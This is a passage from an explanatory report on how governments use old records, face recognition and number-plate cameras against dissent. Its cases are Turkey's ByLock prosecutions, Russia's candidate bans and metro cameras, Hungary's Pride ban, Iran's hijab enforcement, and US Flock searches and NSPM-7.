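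The Turkish authorities had identified around 100,000 ByLock users, and about 8,500 complaints similar to Yalçınkaya's were already pending at the European Court of Human Rights, according to its press release *Grand Chamber judgment Yuksel Yalcinkaya v. Turkiye* (2023). The Court cannot quash a conviction, so the applicants had to go back to the courts that had convicted them. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024 and convicted him again. Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the European Court found that another 239 people had not had a fair trial.

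In four judgments of 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found similar violations affecting 2,659 people. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) reports the most recent figures, which come from the Turkish government. By October 2026, Turkish courts had granted 1,499 of the 1,598 requests for a retrial, but only 24 of those cases (1.6%) had ended in a final acquittal. The rest were still before trial or appeal courts, so the percentage reflects how slowly the cases are moving and does not yet show how they will end. Many of the applicants will have served their sentences by then.

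In May 2026, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights extended its reasoning beyond ByLock in *Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026). Şaban Yasak had supervised students in the movement's educational network between 2011 and 2014 and was sentenced to seven and a half years. Yeşil (2026) describes the evidence in *Broadening the Yalçınkaya Precedent*: witnesses who testified under a leniency law, social security records of employment, phone contacts with other suspects, and a deposit of 2,000 lira (roughly €700) at Bank Asya after the movement's leaders appealed for support. The government conceded at the hearing that none of these acts was illegal at the time. The judges found a violation of Article 7 because the Turkish courts had described how the movement changed over the years but had not shown that Yasak knew of its criminal aims.

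Seven of the 17 judges disagreed. They thought that whether evidence proves intent is a question of fair trial, and that the majority was acting as a further court of appeal. An earlier panel of the Court had unanimously found no violation in the case. But the majority's view seems better when the evidence is ordinary records. A payroll entry or a bank transfer can show that a person had a connection with a movement, but it looks the same whether the person was plotting a coup or teaching mathematics. If judges don't have to ask which the person was doing, the state can treat anyone with an old connection as a member by changing its view of the organisation.

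### The Russian election law of 2021

In Russia, members of parliament introduced a bill on 4 May 2021 to bar people linked to "extremist" organisations from standing for election, and President Putin signed it a month later, on 4 June, according to SOVA Center's *The Law Prohibiting People Involved In Activities Of Extremist Organizations* (2021). On 9 June a Moscow court declared three organisations of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny extremist, including his Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of campaign offices. Russia held a parliamentary election that September.

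A 2021 Russian law barred leaders of organisations that courts had ruled extremist from standing for election for five years, including people who had led them in the three years before the ruling. Russian Election Monitor's *Deprival of passive suffrage* explains that ordinary members and donors were barred for three years. The Moscow Times' *Targeting Navalny, Putin Bans Extremist-Linked Election Candidates* (2021) reported that the law could affect tens of thousands of people who had given money to Navalny's network. Anyone who donated before June 2021 had given to an organisation that was legal at the time.

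When ten people tried to stand for the council of Berdsk, a town in Siberia, the authorities used existing police files to establish their involvement in Navalny's organisations. The European Court of Human Rights' *Selishcheva and Others v. Russia* (2025) describes the files, which were held by the police Centre for Combating Extremism. They recorded who went to protests against Navalny's arrest, who collected signatures for opposition candidates and who followed his foundation's accounts on social media. One entry concerned a woman who had shared personal photographs of Navalny, and another concerned a lawyer who had advised detained protesters. The police had gathered all this while the organisations were legal. Once the law changed, they did not have to gather anything more before writing to the justice ministry, which then wrote to the electoral commissions.

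For people who were not members or employees, the law required a court decision establishing their involvement. The applicants pointed out that no court had made such a decision, but the town court dismissed this as irrelevant. Meduza's *Get off my ballot* (2021) reports that officials elsewhere turned away the Navalny ally Oleg Stepanov in June, before the extremism ruling had taken full legal effect and before he had formally reached the stage at which a commission could reject a candidate.

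In May 2025 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Russia had violated the applicants' rights to private life, expression and assembly. Nobody sharing a post could have foreseen that a later law would bar them from standing for election because of it. The judges objected separately to the police files, which had no clear legal basis, no rules on deletion and no way for the people in them to challenge their contents. They awarded each applicant €10,000, but payment is unlikely because Russia left the Council of Europe, the Court's parent organisation, in 2022 and took no part in the case.

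Some Russians have faced much harsher penalties than losing the right to stand for a town council. Lilia Chanysheva ran Navalny's office in the city of Ufa until the network closed in April 2021, before the court ruled it extremist. Police arrested her that November, and in 2023 a court sentenced her to seven and a half years in prison for taking part in an extremist organisation. She left Russia in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Prosecutors have also used bank records to charge people who kept donating small sums to Navalny's foundation after the ban. Moscow's face-recognition cameras had given police another way to find his supporters.

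### The case for banning parties

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist who had emigrated to the United States, argued in 1937 that democracies had to become militant. Fascist parties used free speech, free elections and seats in parliament to win power, and then abolished all three. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932. If a state waits until such a party breaks the law on a large scale, the party may already run the police. A ban takes away the party's money, offices and candidates while judges can still enforce it.

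A party's rivals often decide whether it is too dangerous to allow. West Germany dealt with this problem by giving the decision to its Constitutional Court alone. The Court banned a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it found the aims of the far-right NPD unconstitutional but refused to ban it because the party had no realistic prospect of achieving them.

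The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, applies similar conditions. Its *Guidelines on the Prohibition and Dissolution of Political Parties and Analogous Measures* accept a ban only where a party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic order. Wanting to change the constitution peacefully is not enough. Governments should first consider whether the party is a real danger and whether "less radical measures" would do. *Guidelines on Political Party Regulation*, which the Commission wrote with OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring body, requires that the decision always belong to an independent court. The South African and Russian bans fall far short of these conditions. Loewenstein argued for protecting elections from a party that would abolish them, so his argument also gives little support to a government that has already weakened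 the courts and the press.

Even a justified ban does not settle how a state should treat people who belonged to the party before the ban. The argument for punishing past membership is that members can resign the day before a ban and regroup the day after, and the American party's mass expulsion of foreigners in 1939 shows that such tactics are a problem. But a state can deal with them by punishing people who continue the organisation under another name, which is new conduct.

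Excluding former leaders from office is more defensible than prosecuting them. In *Ždanoka v. Latvia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights let Latvia keep a politician out of parliament because she had been active in the Communist Party after January 1991, when the party's leaders backed an attempt to overthrow the newly independent government. Latvia's rule covered people who stayed active after a particular attack on the state, and Latvian courts had examined what she did, whereas Russia's rule covered people who had followed a social media account.

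A democracy under real pressure can also exclude too many people, as Moldova did. After its Constitutional Court banned the pro-Russian Șor party in 2023, parliament barred people connected with the party from standing for election. The Venice Commission and OSCE/ODIHR's *Joint Opinion on Amendments to the Electoral Code and other Related Laws*, which examined the rule, notes that most democracies have some way of banning a party as a body. Excluding individuals goes further, and the Constitutional Court struck down two versions of Moldova's rule within six months.

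West Germany's criminal code allowed prosecutors to charge people for work they had done for a party before the Constitutional Court banned it, though only once the ban was in place. In 1961 the Court declared this provision void because the constitution allows parties to operate until the Court bans them, and the state cannot permit people to work for a party and later punish them for it.

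## How are existing systems used against protest and dissent in Hungary, Russia and Iran?

Police need old records to find someone who left a party years ago. Marchers are easier to find because their faces are visible in the street, and police only need a way to match those faces to names. Hungary's police already had a face register when parliament banned Pride marches in 2025. Moscow's police had cameras in the metro, and Iran's police had traffic cameras, which they used against women driving with their hair uncovered.

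### Hungary's face register

Hungary's parliament passed the act on the face register in 2015, and police first used the register in criminal investigations. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), written by the Hungarian rights groups Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee for a United Nations expert on freedom of assembly, describes how its use later expanded. In 2024 police gained access to the register for infractions punishable by detention, which included none of the infractions connected with demonstrations. The amendments of 18 March 2025, which banned Pride marches, also dropped the detention requirement. Without that change, police would have had to stop marchers and ask for their papers.

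Police in Hungary film almost every demonstration, using vehicles and drones as well as hand-held cameras at large ones. To identify someone, an officer opens an infraction case, which can be done on the spot without a judge's permission, and sends a still picture of the face to the facial recognition system. The software turns the picture into a template, compares it with the register and returns codes for the five closest faces. Police then choose which of the five may be the person they filmed. The law also provides for trained experts to compare the faces, but infraction cases can go through the automatic procedure instead.

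At least four of the five faces belong to somebody other than the marcher, unless the register holds several pictures of the same person. A tourist without Hungarian documents is probably not in the register, and then all five would be wrong. Nobody outside the government knows how often police choose the wrong face. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked, police said they did not collect figures on wrongful identifications, and the authorities refused to disclose the software's name, accuracy or speed. The Union also asked what would happen if the system identified thousands of demonstrators at once. The authorities replied only that the law allowed them to merge related cases.

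The maximum fine for joining a banned march is 200,000 forints (about €500), according to bne IntelliNews' *Opposition lights smoke flares sings Soviet anthem in parliament*. A marcher cannot do community service or go to jail instead of paying, which closes off a traditional form of civil disobedience. After 30 days the authorities can collect the fine as unpaid tax, even while an appeal is pending. Organisers of a banned march risk up to a year in prison. Covering one's face at a demonstration carries the same penalty, so a marcher can hide from the cameras only by committing a more serious offence.

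### The child-protection argument

The ban was based on a 2021 law that restricted under-18s' access to depictions of homosexuality and gender change in schools, the media and advertising. The 2025 amendment extended this restriction to assemblies. According to its official reasoning, Hungary should allow only assemblies that respect children's right to proper physical, mental and moral development. The prime minister, Viktor Orbán, wrote on X, "We won't let woke ideology endanger our kids" (The Express Tribune, *Hungary bans annual Budapest Pride march*, 2025). In April parliament also amended the constitution so that children's rights outrank every other right except the right to life (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, 2025).

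States do restrict what children can see, and parents cannot switch off a march as they can a television. But the 2021 law covered any depiction of homosexuality, so a fully clothed couple carrying a placard could break it. In two judgments of 2025, Hungary's Supreme Court went further and accepted that police could ban an assembly because one of its speakers was known to be gay or transgender. Keeping children from seeing a march also does not explain why the face rule let police match the faces of people who dropped litter or jaywalked.

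Dávid Bedő, an opposition member of parliament, said the changes were aimed at "any assembly that is organised by the opposition", according to the BBC's *Hungary's parliament votes to limit rights of dual nationals and LGBTQ+ people*. The police bans listed in Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Hungary 2025* only partly confirm this. The banned assemblies include a human rights celebration and a protest against an earlier ban, but no party rally.

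The legal objections concerned both the ban and the register. Hungarian law does not define key words such as "depicts" and "substantial element", and police applied them inconsistently. Police accepted four demonstrations for 17 May 2025, then on 26 May banned a larger march with the same agenda because it resembled earlier Pride marches. ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026) records that the Supreme Court overturned this ban on 31 May. By then the organisers had too little time to prepare, so they chose a new date. Police banned the march again, and after several more rounds the Supreme Court upheld the ban.

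*New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska and colleagues, 2025) argues that Hungary's facial recognition rule breaches European Union law, which lets police process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary. The rule covers every infraction, however trivial, and makes no attempt to separate necessary cases from others. This objection seems stronger than the paper's argument under the EU's AI Act, which depends on how quickly police would run the matches. No court has ruled on either argument.

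### The march of June 2025

Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, tried to get round the ban by declaring Pride a municipal event, which would not count as an assembly under the act. Police rejected this and banned the march. It took place on 28 June anyway and was the largest in its history. Vatai's *„Számítunk pár fős ellentüntetésre”* (2026) puts attendance at more than 300,000, compared with 35,000 the year before. The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000. ECNL, a European group that works on the law of civic organisations, gives 200,000 to 300,000 in *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*.

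Police did not intervene, and the authorities announced that they would not open infraction cases against participants. People reported seeing face-recognition vans at the march, and again at the Pride march in the southern city of Pécs that October. Police could have used such vans to match faces, but there is no public evidence that they did.

Police could have identified people even in a crowd that size. At five minutes a face, the figure used earlier for checking a proposed match, identifying 250,000 people would have taken about 20,800 hours, or four weeks' work for 130 officers. They could also have fined a few hundred people as an example. But fining anyone would have meant singling out a few voters from a very popular crowd less than a year before an election, and the government probably thought this would do it too much political harm.

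The threat of identification failed to keep people at home, and may have brought some of them out. Zita Hrubi, a spokesperson for Budapest Pride, said that much of the crowd came more to oppose the government than to support the gay and transgender community. The turnout is therefore weak evidence of how the threat would affect a smaller march for a less popular cause, where each person has more reason to think that police will identify them.

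In February 2026 prosecutors charged two people, Karácsony and Géza Buzás-Hábel, the organiser of the march in Pécs. Both were already well known, so prosecutors did not need the register to identify them.

### After the change of government

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026, and Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May. In between, on 21 April, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-769/22 that the 2021 law violated EU rules on services and data protection, as well as the rights to human dignity, non-discrimination and free expression. Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, a chronology for the legal journal eucrim, notes that the Court also found a breach of the EU's founding values for the first time. The Court called the measures a "coordinated series of discriminatory measures".

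The case concerned the 2021 law, so the Court did not rule on the march ban or the facial recognition rule. But the march ban relied on the 2021 law to define what it prohibited, and prosecutors in Budapest and Pécs cited the judgment when they dropped both cases on 4 June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride Related Charges* (2026).

Police accepted the Pride march of 27 June 2026 although the text of the ban had not changed. The Budapest police chief said only that they had found no reason to forbid it. As Czene reported in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026), Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union thought this suggested that police had banned the 2025 march because the prime minister wanted them to, and allowed the next one because the government had changed. Hegyi pointed out that police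 could have given a sound legal reason, that EU law takes precedence over national law, but did not.

The child-protection reform that parliament passed on 13 October removed the ban on "portraying" or "promoting" sexual and gender diversity to minors. The new text, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026), protects them from material that can "seriously impair the child's physical, intellectual, emotional or moral development". The clause on assemblies refers to this law, so the change should remove the main ground for banning a Pride march. If the clause stays in force, however, a later government could try to argue that a march does serious harm of this kind. The new wording is uncomfortably close to the reasoning of 2025, which also referred to moral development, but the Court of Justice's judgment would weigh against such an argument.

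The rule that lets police match faces for every infraction was still in force in June 2026, when rights groups asked the government to repeal it, according to XpatLoop's *NGOs Call for Repeal of Laws that Prevent Pride Parades in Hungary* (2026). Accounts of the October reform describe changes to what children may see but mention no change to the use of the face register. The rule therefore appears to have stayed in force after the offence that prompted it ended.

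### Glukhin and the Moscow metro

Simon and colleagues relied partly on *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), in which the European Court of Human Rights first ruled on police use of face recognition against a protester. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for taking part in peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about Kotov's case. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on Telegram and arrested Glukhin in the metro a week later. He said they told him that face-recognition cameras had located him.

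A court fined Glukhin 20,000 roubles (about €280). In Russia, a person protesting alone usually does not have to notify the authorities, unless they use an object that can be quickly put up and taken down. The court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object.

The Russian government neither confirmed nor denied using face recognition. Russian law did not require police to record such searches or tell the person concerned, so Glukhin could not have proved that they used it. The European judges inferred that they had from the speed of the identification and the lack of any other explanation. They unanimously found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. They accepted that police may need such technology against serious crime, but Glukhin's protest had endangered nobody. They also criticised Russian law for placing almost no limits on when police could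 use the cameras, on whom, and with whose permission.

Moscow later promoted face recognition in the metro as a convenient way to pay. From October 2021, passengers could link a picture of their face to a bank card and go through a turnstile by looking at a camera. Police were already using the cameras to search for people by then, as Glukhin's arrest shows. The payment service gave passengers a reason to welcome the cameras, and those who signed up also supplied a good picture of themselves.

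After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began using Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, to stop people before they protested. Cameras at metro entrances recognised people whom police had detained at earlier demonstrations, and officers took them to a police station, often on public holidays such as Russia Day on 12 June. Police released many of them after a few hours without charge. These were the 141 detentions mentioned earlier.

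This is a crude form of person-based forecasting. Police assume that someone who protested last year will protest on the holiday, and act before anything has happened. They can never find out how often they were wrong, because once they detain someone, they cannot see whether that person would have protested or gone to work. An alert requires no offence, new or existing. Someone only has to add a name to the list. The authorities later said they would use the city's cameras to find men avoiding military service.

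### Extremist symbols and internet searches

Russia's Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist in 2023, after a closed hearing without a defendant. No organisation of that name exists, so police and judges have to decide who takes part in it. Leading an extremist organisation can bring up to ten years in prison. Showing its symbol, which courts have taken to include the rainbow flag, can bring up to 15 days in detention, and a second offence can bring up to four years in prison.

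Two days after the ruling, police raided several gay clubs and bars in Moscow, and guests said officers photographed their passports. The ban on Navalny's network had let police use files they already held, but this designation gave them an occasion to collect new ones. Even guests who were not charged may now be in police records as visitors to a gay club.

People in Russia can also be prosecuted for old posts, because courts generally treat a post as being displayed for as long as it stays online. On this view, someone who posted a rainbow flag in 2020 and has not deleted it is breaking the law today, and the court can say that it is punishing present conduct. This formally respects the principle of legality, but a person with ten years of posts has to remember all of them and guess which will next become illegal, while police can find them by searching.

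Since 1 September 2025, Russian law has punished not only what people show to others but also deliberate internet searches for material they know to be extremist. The fine is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles (roughly €30 to €50). The law mainly covers a justice ministry list of more than 5,000 books, songs, videos and other items. The digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that police would have to prove intent, so nobody would be fined for an accidental click. Ekaterina Mizulina, who runs a pro-government group that reports illegal content, objected that the law could make her own organisation's work an offence.

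An online search has no witness or victim to report it, but police can learn of one by looking through a person's phone or getting records from a company. Russian laws from 2016 already required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' connections for up to three years and to give the security services access to them. Encryption usually hides what a customer types from an internet provider, but a search engine receives the words. In 1995, no company had a record of what people looked up in a library, so parliament could hardly have expected anyone to enforce such an offence.

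### Hijab enforcement in Iran

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since 1983. For most of that time the state enforced the rule through patrols, whose officers had to stop women individually in the street. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed at least 551 people in suppressing them, according to the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. Many women stopped covering their hair, and any arrest in the street could now draw a crowd.

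Iranian police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women without a headscarf. The best-documented method relies on traffic cameras and the vehicle register. When a camera photographs a car with a woman without a headscarf in it, police use the plate to identify the registered owner, who receives a text message. After repeated messages, police can order the owner to keep the car off the road, or they can impound it.

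The police said that by mid-June 2023 they had sent almost a million warnings, ordered about 133,000 cars off the road, confiscated 2,000 and referred 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. If these figures are right, they referred about one person to court for every 250 warnings. Text messages let the police warn far more women in two months than the courts could have tried, and anyone who needed a car for work had a strong reason to obey.

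The message goes to the owner of the car, who may be the woman's father, husband or employer. An owner who was not in the car can still lose the use of it, and so has a reason to tell her to cover her hair. A misread plate or misjudged picture can lead to the same penalty for someone who was not involved.

In March 2025 the fact-finding mission also described Nazer, a mobile app that police and people they have vetted can use to report seeing an uncovered woman in a car, giving the number plate, place and time. The app flags the car to police and can trigger a message to its owner. In September 2024 an update let users also report women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission reported that the authorities had flown drones over Tehran and southern Iran to watch for uncovered women, and had installed face-recognition software at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran.

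Nazer needs less technology than Sfera or the Hungarian register. A volunteer decides whether a woman is breaking the rule, and the software only has to find the owner of the car. This avoids much of the difficulty of training a program to recognise a loose headscarf, but a neighbour with a grudge can report a plate as easily as someone who sincerely believes in the rule.

The mission had concluded in 2024 that Iran's repression of the protests included crimes against humanity, among them persecution of women. Iran's government rejected the findings as biased and says it is enforcing a law rooted in religion. Many Iranian women share the belief behind the rule, which gives them a reason to wear a headscarf but is a weaker reason to fine women who do not share it.

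In 2024 Iran's authorities approved a much harsher hijab law, with heavy fines, prison terms that could reach ten years or more and a wider duty to use surveillance. It was due to take effect that December, but the Supreme National Security Council put it on hold. President Masoud Pezeshkian had warned that it would set the state against the public. The law was still on hold at the end of 2025, by which time many women in Tehran went out with their hair uncovered. The 1983 hijab requirement and the cameras remained in place. Since then, Iran has had mass protests and been attacked by the United States and Israel in 2026, and it is unclear how much police still use the cameras against women.

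### Which came first

Hungary had its register ten years before it created the offence, and parliament needed only one new rule to connect them. In Iran the offence was forty years older than the cameras, which allowed the state to resume enforcing a rule that officers could no longer safely enforce in person. In Russia the order varies, and holiday detentions require no offence. Russian restrictions on protest came before the metro cameras, but the ban on rainbow symbols and the search offence came after the systems that help police enforce them.

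A rule against new offences would have protected the Hungarian marchers but not the Iranian drivers. A limit on face matching would have protected the marchers and Glukhin, but not the drivers, whom police traced through their number plates.

Most of the penalties in all three countries were small. Police would not spend a week of a detective's time to collect a €50 fine, so enforcing such penalties depends on identification that takes little police time.

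## How far has this gone in the United States and Britain?

An American police officer can search for one car across most of the country from a single screen. Flock Safety sells number-plate cameras to police forces, towns and homeowners' associations. The software records each car's plate, make and colour, details such as a roof rack, and the time and place. Thousands of law-enforcement agencies in 49 states can search and share the data, according to Fortune (2026).

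Flock Safety stresses that each customer owns the data from its own cameras, and that working with immigration authorities is "a local decision". A police chief can keep the data private, share them with chosen agencies or join a national pool. Police forces in the pool can search each other's cameras, so a town with ten cameras gains access to tens of thousands and has a strong reason to join. Thousands of these local contracts have produced something close to a national record of car journeys, though Congress never voted to create one.

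In practice, local agencies did not always decide who could see their data. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois plate data, which state law restricts. Flock said this was a pilot programme and paused it. Elsewhere, local agencies gave access themselves. Using public records, the University of Washington Center for Human Rights found that at least eight agencies in Washington state had shared their cameras directly with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025 (*Leaving the Door Wide Open*, 2025).

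### What officers typed

Flock's software asks officers to give a reason or case number for each search, and it used to copy the entry into the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. Anyone who obtained one town's log could read what officers in other states had typed. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used the log of Danville, Illinois, to identify more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal immigration authorities or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement. Being in the country without permission has long been a violation, usually a civil one, so immigration agents gained a much easier way to find people without needing any new law.

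The best-known search was made in May 2025 by a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, who was looking for a woman. The deputy searched about 6,800 camera networks, including some in states where abortion is legal, and wrote that the reason was that she had had an abortion. The search covered more than 83,000 cameras, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Phoning 6,800 agencies at ten minutes a call would have taken one officer more than six months of full-time work.

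The sheriff said that the woman's family feared she was bleeding to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock also said the search was meant to find someone at risk, and accused its critics of misrepresenting it. But records that came to light that October showed that deputies had opened a "death investigation" concerning the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman. The prosecutors said they could not, because Texas's abortion ban applies to those who provide abortions and exempts the patient. The deputies may have both worried about the woman and wanted to build a case. Either way, the search shows how far police can look for someone whose own conduct was not an offence, in connection with a ban that took effect only in 2022.

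Officers also searched for people who had been near protests. EFF analysed the logs of about 12 million searches from December 2024 to October 2025 and found hundreds that officers had linked to demonstrations. On the day of a rally about how immigration policy affects mental health, police in Lubbock, Texas, twice searched 5,966 networks for a Tennessee plate, giving the reason "protest veh". Police in Grand Rapids, Michigan, ran five searches of roughly 650 networks with the reason "Protest". Some of the searches concerned threats against protesters, which police have good reason to investigate, but many others named no crime.

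Hundreds of searches in 12 million is a tiny share, but the figure counts only searches where officers wrote the reason down. A search logged as "investigation" would not be included. As the ACLU of Oregon argues, a log that depends on officers describing their own motives is a weak check on them. The officers who did record the reason were either careless or saw nothing wrong with what they were doing, and the second group may be more revealing. According to Techdirt, EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used terms for Romani people, often slurs, as the reason for a search, in many cases without mentioning any suspected crime.

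These logs have since become less informative. *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, published by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked?, quotes an officer's reply to a records request. The officer explained that since 11 December 2025 the network logs have left out officers' names and the plates they searched for, to protect officers and active investigations. Officers now pick a reason from a list, according to the site. A list can stop officers from running a search for "protest", but it can also make such a search look like any other.

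In August 2026 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, announced that cities could block outside searches tied to immigration. The software probably recognises these searches by the reason an officer selects. If so, officers could avoid the block by selecting a different reason.

Police have also used the cameras to enforce minor offences. Stop Flock's *Articles & Evidence*, a campaign site's index of reporting, summarises an EFF article from March 2026 about a Georgia state trooper who used Flock footage to fine a motorcyclist for holding a phone, which was also already an offence. Flock had said that police did not use its cameras to enforce traffic rules.

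### The antifa order and NSPM-7

On 22 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order designating antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a collection of far-left groups and activists with no common leader or membership list. In the order, *Designating Antifa as a Domestic Terrorist Organization* (White House, 2025), Trump accused antifa of armed standoffs, organised riots and assaults on officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

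Trump's order designating antifa a domestic terrorist organisation did not make it a crime to belong to antifa or support it. American law lets the government designate foreign terrorist organisations and makes it a crime to knowingly give them money or other help. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Designating Antifa as Domestic Terrorist Group* points out that there is no similar provision for domestic groups. Trump told agencies to use "all applicable authorities" against antifa's "illegal operations", so the instruction covered only conduct that was already illegal. The House Republican Policy Committee, which supported the order, called it the first time a president had designated a domestic terrorist organisation.

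Three days later Trump signed a memorandum known as NSPM-7. In the White House's *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), he cited the assassination that month of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the killing of a healthcare executive in 2024, two attempts on his own life, an attempt to kill a Supreme Court justice, a fatal shooting at an ICE facility in Dallas, and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on ICE officers. He argued that organised, funded campaigns lay behind these crimes, and that police should therefore investigate the networks and intervene before the violence happens.

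This is a serious argument, because police need to act before an assassination happens. The attacks were real. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, counted five left-wing attacks and one right-wing attack in the first half of 2025, the first time in three decades that left-wing attacks had outnumbered right-wing ones. But these are small numbers, and Trump offered no evidence in the memorandum that one network connected the attacks.

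NSPM-7 creates no new offence either. In it, Trump listed existing crimes for investigators to prioritise, including assaulting federal officers, arson, money laundering, conspiracy and helping terrorists. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the memorandum creates no new legal authority but signals aggressive use of existing statutes. In *Enemies of the State* (2026), written for the advocacy group Free Press, Jindia and Benavidez call it a blueprint for suppressing dissent but accept that it gives the government no new powers.

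NSPM-7 mainly affects whom the authorities investigate. Trump named "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the common threads of the violence, along with extremism on migration, race and gender and hostility to traditional views on family and religion. He told the attorney general to identify further "indicia" that could help investigators prevent attacks. Millions of adults hold at least one of these views, so if investigators started from them, almost everyone they investigated would be innocent, as with the airline passengers. In *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025), Hina Shamsi of the ACLU treats the memorandum as proof that "terrorism" is a slippery category. Trump limited the memorandum to what existing law allows, so speech is still constitutionally protected, but this helps a defendant in court more than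 a person who never learns that an investigator has opened a file on them.

In the memorandum, Trump also told the Treasury to trace funding and advise banks on when to report suspicious transactions. He told the tax authority, the IRS, to refer organisations that finance political violence for possible prosecution. Banks keep records for years, so an investigator can look up donations made long before September 2025.

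### How agencies have applied them

On 4 December 2025 the attorney general, Pam Bondi, sent instructions on NSPM-7 to all federal prosecutors and law-enforcement agencies, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. Bondi told the agencies to search their existing files for intelligence on antifa and pass it to the FBI. This was a nationwide search of old records, using a category that the president had created ten weeks earlier.

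The FBI has since set up a centre to oversee NSPM-7 investigations and works with the IRS on inquiries into non-profit groups, as the political scientist Melinda Haas describes in *Trump Admin’s Campaign Against ‘Radical Left Terrorism’* (The Conversation, 2026). In July 2026 the State Department hosted representatives of more than 65 countries at a meeting on left-wing terrorism, where Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused Iran and Cuba of helping to fund the movement but offered no evidence. Jindia and Benavidez report that homeland-security officials have investigated more than 150 non-profit groups in the name of election integrity. Little is publicly known about most of these inquiries, so it is hard to judge how many began with evidence of a crime.

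The main case to reach a verdict concerns an attack that predates both documents. Late on 4 July 2025 a group dressed in black went to the Prairieland Detention Center in Alvarado, Texas, where ICE held people awaiting deportation. They threw fireworks, slashed tyres and sprayed graffiti. When a police officer arrived, Benjamin Song opened fire and hit the officer in the neck. The officer survived. The Justice Department's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026) describes eleven firearms, body armour and chat messages about what to bring. Defence lawyers said the group had no antifa ties and had planned a demonstration with fireworks, according to OPB's *8 accused of antifa ties convicted on terrorism charges* (2026).

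In March 2026 a jury convicted all nine defendants, eight of them of providing material support to terrorists. This offence dates from 1994 and covers helping people who commit any of a list of federal crimes. In this case the crimes were the destruction of government property and the attempted murder of an officer. Prosecutors did not have to prove that antifa existed, as Osibamowo (2026) explains in *The DOJ says it won its first terrorism trial against antifa*. The dozens of pages of jury instructions mentioned antifa once. While the lawyers were drafting them, Judge Mark Pittman asked why it mattered whether the defendants belonged to antifa or "the Methodist Women's Auxiliary of Weatherford". FBI director Kash Patel said the government had never before brought this charge against people accused of being antifa members. The prosecution applied an existing offence in a new way and did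 not breach the principle of legality.

The evidence was more troubling than the charge, because prosecutors cited the defendants' black clothing, their use of the encrypted app Signal and their switching off their phones or putting them in signal-blocking bags. Switching off a phone was much better evidence in Texas than in Xinjiang, where officials treated it as suspicious on its own, because the Texas jury also heard about guns, planning messages and a shooting. But only Song fired at the police, and such details may have counted for more against defendants who neither planned nor carried out a shooting. Anne Speckhard, an extremism researcher whom the defence had wanted to call as an expert, told Osibamowo that protesters of all political persuasions increasingly dress in black and use encrypted messages. The prosecutor told jurors that the defendants were on trial for tactics that helped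 in the ambush of an officer, not for their beliefs.

Judges sentenced Song to 100 years, Maricela Rueda to 70 and six others to 50 each. Daniel Sanchez Estrada, who was not at the protest, received 30 years. In *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* (2026), Sledge describes Sanchez Estrada's crime as moving a box of antifascist booklets. The Justice Department says he hid evidence from a grand jury, including material on planning an insurrection. In either account, the sentence is long for concealing papers, and it reflects federal guidelines that increase penalties for crimes linked to terrorism.

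At least four defendants have appealed, Osibamowo (2026) reports in *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions*. The appeal court may have to decide how much weight clothing and private messages can carry as evidence. Prosecutors in Minnesota charged 15 alleged antifa members with conspiracy in June, according to Cathell (2026) in *Seven more members of Texas antifa terrorist cell handed lengthy prison sentences*. An indictment is only an accusation, and a case without a shooting would be a harder test of the government's approach.

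### Choosing drivers and reading posts

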